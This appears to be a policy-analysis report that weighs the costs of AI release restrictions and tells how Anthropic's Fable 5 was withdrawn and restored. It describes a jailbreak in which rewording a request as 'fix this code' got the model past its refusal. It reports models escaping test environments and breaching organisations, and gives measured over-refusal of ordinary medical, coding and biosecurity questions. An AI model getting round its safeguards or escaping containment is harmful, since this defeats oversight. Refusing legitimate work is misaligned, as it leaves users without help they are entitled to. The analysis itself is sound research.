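This argument gives good reason not to rely on practical defences forever, and anyone who shares the forecast will find it difficult to answer, but it gives little reason not to build them now. The AI Futures Project agrees that methods for controlling AI are valuable while systems are still close to human ability, because they give people time to find something better. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The Mossad comparison also concerns an AI that is itself the enemy, not a criminal who uses an obedient one.

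In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The group describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies, and the two have since moved somewhat closer to its view of AI. In the paper, all three call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They don't assume this would lead to superintelligence, and they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change.

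Their position shows that the case for resilience doesn't depend on doubting AI's capabilities. Even the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2 to 10 years from 2025, or between 2027 and 2035, leaves time for resilience to help. A patch installed in 2026 could be useful for a few months to nine years before such an AI made it irrelevant. A funder who accepts that forecast should therefore favour defences that work soon after they are funded, such as checking the flaws already in Anthropic's queue, over a ten-year plan to rebuild the world's software.

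## Have release restrictions cost more than they protected?

A company or government that holds back an AI model gives up whatever good the model would have done. In return, it prevents only the model's marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes a way to estimate marginal risk for models that anyone can download. For each kind of misuse, the analyst works out how much of it happens already and how well existing defences work, then looks for evidence that the model would make it worse. A model that helps criminals write fraudulent emails adds little risk if criminals already send many such emails and spam filters catch most of them.

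The benefits of releasing a model, like the risks, should be measured against what existing tools can already do. If existing tools can find 80 of the 100 flaws in a program and a new model can find 90, releasing the model gives attackers 10 more flaws to exploit and defenders 10 more to fix. Counting all 90 on one side and only 10 on the other would be a mistake. People on both sides of an argument came close to making it in June 2026, after the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days.

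### A head start for defenders

Anthropic imposed the first restrictions in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to its partners in Project Glasswing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports roughly 50 partners at first and 150 by June. One of them, Cloudflare, reported around 2,000 bugs, according to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*. Other software defenders went without the model for about two months.

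On 9 June, Anthropic launched a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing's partners. Both use the same underlying model, but only Fable 5 has a full set of safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When they block something, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

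Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic warned at launch that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

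### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 was available for three days. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, even though Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and so had a financial reason to keep quiet. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

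The two sides disagree about what happened next. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Digital Today reported that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. on Friday giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

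The Commerce Department's order used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government's case rested on how capable the model was. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a jailbreak that would be a nuisance in a weaker model is an emergency in a stronger one. Someone familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of overconfidence for dismissing the jailbreak as an isolated problem instead of fixing it or pausing access. Nolan also cites a more alarming claim from the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak.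 Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

### What the jailbreak did

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, to read Amazon's report. She described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security issues. It refused, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts that test the repairs.

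Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work. Kahn (2026), in *Fix this code*, points out that an attacker could use the same process, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the one exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the capabilities Amazon demonstrated added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

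But a test that Haiku 4.5 can pass reveals little about what only the strongest models can do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If "fix this code" also worked on software with subtler flaws, Fable 5 might have found some that weaker models would miss. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes testing this. Anthropic's statement that the technique exposed no unique ability is therefore well supported for the code in Amazon's report, but much less so for other code.

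A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises this objection about downloadable models, since users may later find a jailbreak or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The objection is weaker for Fable 5 because Anthropic controls access to the model and could change its safeguards after release, which it did within three weeks.

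### The security leaders' letter

On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It gained signatures quickly. Bracy counted nearly 80 in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, and Kahn counted about 100 on 15 June. Around the same time, SC Media counted 126 signatories, including 21 chief executives. By 16 June there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

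The letter argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that security teams used other models for the same work every day. It also said taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were only months behind. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, replied that the letter contradicted itself. He also noted that most defenders would still lack Mythos if the order were lifted, since only Glasswing's partners had it.

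Korman has a point. If other models are nearly as good as Fable 5, attackers gain little from it, but defenders also lose little when it disappears. The signatories could answer that the order hurt only defenders, because they obey the law while attackers will use any model they can get. That is a reasonable argument against the order, but it depends on how much better Fable 5 was than the next-best model for everyday security work, and the letter contains no estimate of this.

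### Losses abroad and the return

Foreign governments and companies had the strongest complaint, since the order named their citizens as the problem. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that many close allies were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. The British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been piloting the model that was switched off.

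Some of the feared damage was commercial. The administration had a programme to promote American AI abroad. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Axios cited an industry source who said foreign customers would hesitate to buy systems that Washington could disable. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation and national security. Neither side offered figures. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could use Opus 4.8 instead, and their loss was the difference between it and the unavailable model.

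The government eased the order on 26 June by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The Indian Express (2026) quotes the conditions from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

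By then, OpenAI had faced the same caution. In late June, it released its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he didn't like the idea of the government picking a company's customers. The limit was temporary, and by August Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, had tested all three models without belonging to OpenAI's programme for approved security users.

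### Fear of the model, or something else?

The order may have had causes other than what the government thought Fable 5 could do. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and took the matter to court. During the dispute over Fable 5, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether her account of the jailbreak was accurate. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute.

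The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, even though OpenAI was not in a similar fight with the Pentagon. This suggests that the concern about capability was real. Anthropic had encouraged that concern. Two days before the order, Amodei called Mythos the "emblematic example" of AI's power and risks and asked for mandatory testing by outsiders.

The government assumed that any way past the safeguards might give access to everything the model could do, which is a conservative assumption but falls short of near-omnipotence. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this standard would halt nearly all new releases, because no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak. It proposed judging a jailbreak by how much it adds beyond existing tools, how many dangerous tasks it works for, and how easily people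 could find and use it. By those criteria, Amazon's method was easy to use, since it took three words, but added little.

The choice of law made the losses much larger. Export controls normally target particular uses, such as building a weapon, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). They were poorly suited to fixing a flaw in an online service. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the directive would have cut off British hospitals while leaving American criminals with access to a model the government considered dangerous. The eventual remedy, a better classifier, had nothing to do with nationality. Outsiders also struggle to assess the government's reasoning because, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites legal commentators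 who called this the first use of export controls against a running AI model.

Officials probably cared about such a modest jailbreak because of the capability assumption, and hundreds of millions of people lost access because of the law. Mutual distrust may be why the two sides couldn't agree on a repair that Friday afternoon. Even if the government was right to worry about Fable 5, it could have asked for the new classifier while leaving most of the service running.

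### The developer's margin of caution

Fable 5's classifiers also block some harmless users, and they continued to do so after the order ended. A classifier in effect scores how dangerous each request looks, and the developer sets the score at which the system blocks it. Lowering that threshold catches more attackers but also produces more of these false positives.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is meant to ensure that someone who tricks the classifier a little reaches only these requests and not the dangerous ones. Anthropic classified Amazon's jailbreak as one that reached only the margin.

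At launch, the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could have been much higher in some fields. If 4% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers interrupted nine out of ten of them, those interruptions would affect only 3.6% of all sessions, yet biologists would find the model almost useless.

Programmers also encountered the safeguards far more often than the average suggests. Davidovich and colleagues ran Fable 5 repeatedly on 89 computing tasks under different security restrictions. In 27.6% of 801 trials, Opus 4.8 answered at least one request in Fable 5's place. Anthropic had reported 20.9% for the same benchmark. The increase may partly reflect the July classifier, which Anthropic admitted would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. But two-thirds of the trials ran under restrictions that Anthropic's test probably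 lacked, so the comparison can't isolate the classifier's effect, for which Anthropic gave no figure.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour in Amazon's report would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic's admission suggests she was at least partly right. In July, after the model returned, she argued that it was still slowing defenders down.

Being passed to Opus 4.8 is a smaller loss than getting no answer. Davidovich and colleagues also recorded outright refusals by five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without extra security restrictions, refusals caused 18 failures in 1,335 trials, or 1.3%, and lowered no model's success rate by more than 2.2 percentage points. All the flagged trials, with and without restrictions, came from 16 of the 89 tasks, several of them about security or protein design. The loss was therefore small for programmers in general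 but potentially large for people who work in those fields.

### The base-rate sum

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless people if attackers are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Out of 10 million requests:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
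| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | 99,999 |
| Answered | 1 | 9,899,901 |

The classifier blocks about 1,010 harmless requests for each malicious one. Catching every attacker would barely change this ratio, because it depends mainly on the false-positive rate and how rare attackers are. To reach a one-to-one ratio, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

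Even such a high ratio doesn't show that the classifier does more harm than good. If each false positive costs the user £1 in wasted time or a poorer answer, the classifier is worthwhile as long as each malicious request it stops would have caused more than about £1,010 of extra harm on average. Only the harm that Fable 5 would add counts, because the attacker can still use Opus 4.8.

Widening the margin is much harder to justify than having a classifier at all. Suppose the developer makes the classifier block requests more readily, so that it catches 99.9% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it now catches 0.9 more malicious ones and blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones, or 444,000 for each extra malicious request caught. If blocking a harmless request costs £1, the change is worthwhile only if the average malicious request would add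 more than £444,000 of harm. Most fraud would add less than that, but bioweapons requests might add more, because even a one-in-a-million chance of causing a £1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of £1 million.

The width of the margin should therefore depend on how capable the developer assumes its model is. A developer that thinks its model adds little to what attackers can already do should block few requests. One that thinks its model could help kill millions of people should accept many false positives. A developer that assumed its model was nearly omnipotent would have no reason to trust any classifier and shouldn't release the model at all.

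Real classifiers differ from this example in two ways. First, their errors are concentrated in particular subjects, as the biology figures show. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity, and found that a low false-positive rate on one set of harmless questions did not carry over to harmless questions on the same subjects as dangerous ones. Some detectors still blocked 9 to 18 of 70 such questions. Second, attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic began keeping business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

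A second check can reduce false positives. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's later model Opus 5 uses a quick detector on every request and passes suspicious ones to another model for a closer look. If the second model cleared 95% of the harmless flagged requests and blocked 95% of the malicious ones, the ratio in the example would fall from about 1,010 to about 53. Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt users less often than Fable 5's.

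### Why biology users lost out

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It had better evidence of marginal risk in biology than Amazon's report had provided for hacking. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapy, and shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict, so the result is a long way from designing a weapon. But it showed that the models could do some useful virology work better than existing tools.

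Harmful biology is also hard to distinguish from medicine by reading a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make victims' blood pressure collapse.

The resulting model often refused to discuss ordinary medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on eight sets of questions. It refused 17.4% of the questions based on US medical licensing exams, and 99.4% of those that asked for possible diagnoses of a rare disease from a list of symptoms. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused none of the rare-disease questions and almost none of the exam questions. Most of the exam questions that Fable 5 missed were not difficult. Of the 258 that it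 refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three of the other models.

Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had answered the refused questions. Davidovich and colleagues had to ask for the fallback to Opus 4.8 in each request, which may explain the difference. If so, some developers who connected Fable 5 to their own software would have received no answer to those questions.

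Refusals can also obstruct the people who guard against biological attacks, because a model that refuses to assess a suspicious sequence can't help screen orders for synthetic DNA. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which several models had to screen 200 biological sequences for danger, 100 of them stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences.

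On 7 August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules defining which subjects are dangerous, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on them. In the company's tests, biology-related interruptions fell by about 85%, while the new version still generally blocked the requests Anthropic wanted to stop. About 85% of the interruptions had therefore been for requests that Anthropic later decided to allow, which is a rough measure of the original margin. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic admits that professional researchers can't yet use it for drug development.

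### What the caution achieved

Anthropic defends the broad block by saying that the alternative was to release nothing. Waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. The public had the model for about 40 days before the August update, not counting the 19-day shutdown. During that time, programmers, analysts and most other users had a better model than they would have had under a delay, and biologists still had the older one. Unless the refusals did serious harm in medicine, this was probably a good trade.

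Later events also support taking attacks by AI seriously. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that by late August, AI models had escaped from test environments and breached several organisations. Newer models have since gone well beyond Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. More than 100 companies signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which predicted that attacks using AI would become far more widespread within months. A developer that had learned to run strong classifiers in June was better prepared for such attacks than one that hadn't.

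But these events don't justify the June order. It did not slow work on the next generation of models, and Moussouris argued that it did not slow Chinese developers either. It also kept defenders from using Fable 5 for 19 days when they could have been preparing. Its clearest benefits were a classifier that blocks one technique, which other models made largely unnecessary, and promises that Anthropic might have made without a shutdown.

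The evidence for the costs is uneven, and there is hardly any for the benefits:

| Restriction | Measured | Only asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected partners | Flaws that the partners found | Attacks prevented; harm to defenders left out |
| Export-control order | 19 days without Fable 5 | Weaker defences; lost exports; allies' distrust; attacks prevented |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Interruptions in under 5% of all sessions and 27.6% of coding trials | How many more false positives the July classifier caused; attacks prevented |
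| Biology classifiers | Refusal rates on medical tests; 85% fewer interruptions after August | Research delayed; attacks prevented |

On this evidence, the order probably did more harm than good, because it removed a widely used service to stop something several other models could do. The classifiers are harder to judge. Anthropic could make that easier by publishing how many blocked requests turn out to be malicious and what share of people in each profession its safeguards interrupt.

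## Do strong claims about AI cost safety advocates their credibility?

Strong claims about AI have probably reduced safety advocates' credibility somewhat, though the evidence suggests a smaller loss than their critics describe. People have less reason to believe a source whose earlier warning seemed to fail. Nautilus reports that this happened in Carnation, a town whose evacuation siren kept sounding when there was no emergency. One resident said that if it went off again, she would probably wait to find out whether the danger was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

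Losing trust in this way can be rational. Suppose a legislator thinks an advocate is equally likely to be a good judge of danger, whose warnings come true 60% of the time, or an alarmist, whose warnings come true 10% of the time. The legislator then gives the advocate's next warning a 35% chance of coming true. If it fails, the chance that the advocate is a good judge drops from 50% to 31%, because alarmists' warnings fail more often. The legislator should then give the second warning a 25% chance of coming true and, if that fails too, give the third an 18% chance.

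An advocate who says disaster is unlikely loses little credibility if none happens. Suppose an advocate warns of a 10% chance of disaster, and we think the advocate is equally likely to be a good judge or an alarmist. Suppose also that such warnings come true 10% of the time from a good judge and 1% of the time from an alarmist. If no disaster happens, the chance that the advocate is a good judge falls only from 50% to 48%.

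Advocates can lose trust when a forecast proves false, but a claim that nobody can check causes a different problem. If someone says AI might kill everyone, nobody can confirm it in time to be useful, and ten safe years wouldn't refute it. Listeners therefore can't judge from what happens whether the person making the claim was careful or careless. Claims about near-omnipotent AI are especially hard to check because nobody can learn what such a system could do by testing existing models.

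People may also distrust a warning because the speaker seems to benefit from it. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and it may hope for rules that hurt its competitors. Better forecasting would do little to remove that suspicion.

### False alarms about the weather

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal.

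Those figures don't show what people did when they heard a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a warning about how they had responded. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. The results imply that a share 10 percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%.

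However, most people didn't know how unreliable their local warnings were. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. The actual false alarm ratio predicted what people did, but their impression of it did not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people notice false alarms and consciously stop believing the forecasters. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) did find that people who saw warnings as inaccurate trusted the US National Weather Service less and were less willing to act, but it asked about a hypothetical warning.

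A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, and the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average ratio in these counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived where every recent warning had been false. With so few counties where warnings were reliable, the study could easily have missed an effect.

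Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can control how many false alarms people receive. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000. The study had 354 participants, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Students were less likely to follow the advice when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. Telling them the probability of frost improved their compliance and their decisions, and helped more than reducing false alarms.

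The prices in this experiment also show why a good adviser may often be wrong. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost exceeds 20%, so on nights when the chance is 25%, the right advice is to salt, even though the salt will be unnecessary three times out of four. A safety advocate can defend an AI warning that didn't come true in the same way, but not after saying the disaster was certain.

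Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested 2,000 people in the UK over ten rounds. In each round, participants saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would spend on protection against extreme weather. In the first nine rounds, one group received accurate forecasts and another received many false alarms. When a warning came in the tenth round, the first group offered 330 points on average and the second offered 305. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but the effect persisted. False alarms in the first three rounds reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three.

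These studies make it plausible that false alarms about AI reduce trust a little, and that the loss lasts. They can't show how much trust is lost, because a tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours and comes from a single agency. Claims about AI can take years to test, and they come from so many people that a listener may blame all of them for one person's mistake. The weather studies also don't imply that advocates should warn less often. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes to get fewer false alarms, because the two effects would roughly cancel out.

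### GPT-2

The usual example of a false alarm about AI is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a language model, in 2019. OpenAI announced in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It published a much smaller version that February and larger ones in May and August. Two Brown University researchers released their own copy of the full-sized model that August. OpenAI published the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

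People who oppose restrictions on AI have cited the episode ever since, usually by saying that OpenAI thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. But OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

The specific worry about GPT-2 still turned out to be excessive. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and no great wave of harm followed, so the nine-month delay can't have prevented much. OpenAI was right to worry about machine-written spam and fake news, but these became common with later and much stronger models. People who remember only the slogan will know about OpenAI's error but not about what it got right.

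The episode also shows that a caveat gives little protection, because opponents in a public argument can repeat the warning and omit the caveat. In the salting experiment, by contrast, people saw the probability next to each forecast.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill about the largest AI models, those costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to guard against disasters such as mass casualties and to be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, after OpenAI, Google, Meta, many investors and some prominent academics opposed it.

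In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unconvincing justifications for the bill united its opponents. This is plausible because the opponents had little else in common. A large company that feared lawsuits and an academic who wanted models to stay free to download could both say that the disasters supporters warned of were science fiction. If supporters had relied on better-documented dangers, such as cyberattacks, some opponents might have stayed neutral.

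But the companies had reason to fight the bill whatever its justification, because it exposed them to new costs and lawsuits. Most legislators also voted for it. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, no matter how people used them, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

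A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law still focuses on catastrophes, defined as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Fear of disaster was therefore still an acceptable reason for legislation once the requirements were lighter. That suggests the burden on companies mattered at least as much as the credibility of the warnings, though the two bills differed in too many ways to separate the effects.

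### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a series of posts that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Coxon said the companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that their systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". Taken literally, those phrases come close to describing near-omnipotent AI.

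Colleagues who had stayed at the company supported him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also estimated the danger, but others reported his estimate differently. According to GZERO Media, he gave AI around a 10% chance of killing everyone in the next decade. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), gives it as over 10% this decade. The two versions differ in both probability and deadline, and a critic could later hold Hubinger to either.

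Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Days later, he published an essay calling for slower AI development and for outside evaluators working inside AI companies. GZERO Media reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the idea, and that President Trump immediately rejected it because it might give China the lead. Trump also spoke of a conspiracy against AI and said people who proposed regulation were traitors.

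A more modest warning probably would not have persuaded Trump. His main objection to a slowdown was the risk of losing to China, which applies whether the danger is extinction or a series of cyberattacks. In June, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a fairly modest jailbreak, so officials were willing to believe that a model could be dangerous. They would act on that belief to restrict one company's product, but not to slow the whole American industry.

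Other critics did object to the strength of the claims. In GZERO Media, the political scientist Ian Bremmer called the argument that AI will destroy the world vague. When pressed for details, Coxon suggested that AI might make a new virus or attack critical infrastructure. Bremmer thinks such events would be crises, not the end of civilisation, and wants advocates to warn about cyberattacks and bioweapons instead.

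Bremmer reassured readers partly by pointing out that AI was not yet better than most people at most tasks. That isn't much comfort, because an AI needs only a few dangerous skills to do great damage, and some models had already escaped their test environments that summer. But Coxon's answer partly supports Bremmer's advice. An AI with many limits could still help make a virus or damage a power grid, so Coxon could have argued for caution without saying that AI would be able to hack anything.

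Bremmer also listed earlier panics about printing, radio and television. AI safety advocates had no part in those panics, but a listener may still count them as failed warnings about technology. The comparison is weak evidence about AI because it leaves out technologies that did prove dangerous. Even so, advocates can't avoid the comparison by improving their own record.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal criticizes claims that are hard to check, and discusses a 2025 RAND study that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. As the essay describes it, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but found extinction by global warming plausible because AI might secretly produce huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The essay objects that an AI able to secretly take over so much industry could presumably build more warheads too.

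Critics can fairly object to how people choose capability assumptions. If a planner gives the AI a new power whenever a scenario requires one, no evidence could count against the conclusion. Such work would be easier to believe if planners stated the AI's powers in advance and kept them the same in every scenario.

Both critics still take AI's risks seriously. Bremmer wants an independent international body to manage them, much as central banks manage risks to the financial system, and Breakthrough Journal accepts that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI. The strong claims lowered both critics' trust in the people who made them, but both still support safety measures.

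### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Bremmer suggests that AI companies also gain from frightening people. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and talk of enormous power might excite investors. A slowdown could help companies that were struggling to pay for and build enough data centres. He thinks AI companies' leaders exaggerate, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without realising it.

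In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also points to people who gave up or risked money to speak. Coxon probably lost shares worth millions of dollars by resigning, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024.

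Alexander also argues that some company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he already worried that competing companies would neglect safety. Alexander adds that Amodei constantly told colleagues at OpenAI that their work was too dangerous to release.

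This is convincing evidence that companies didn't invent the fear to sell products. It is weaker evidence against Bremmer's suggestion that leaders exaggerate without realising it, because someone can sincerely believe something for years and still emphasise it more when it becomes useful. Amodei's long record also lets critics who think GPT-2 was a false alarm say he has been wrong before.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported an essay in which Amodei said that much of the alarm about AI in 2023 and 2024 used exaggerated language that sounded like religion or science fiction. He thought the later swing towards talking about AI's opportunities was also a mistake, because real danger was closer than it had been in 2023. If he is right, people who had tired of the earlier warnings were less receptive to later ones, just as the evidence was getting stronger.

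### Do extinction warnings crowd out other concerns?

A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*: "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or something comparably final.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of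 causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how serious they would be.

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, it raised ratings of AI's ability to cause them by 0.18 points. The best evidence of a reduction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But that result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment. Throughout, people considered present harms more likely than extinction.

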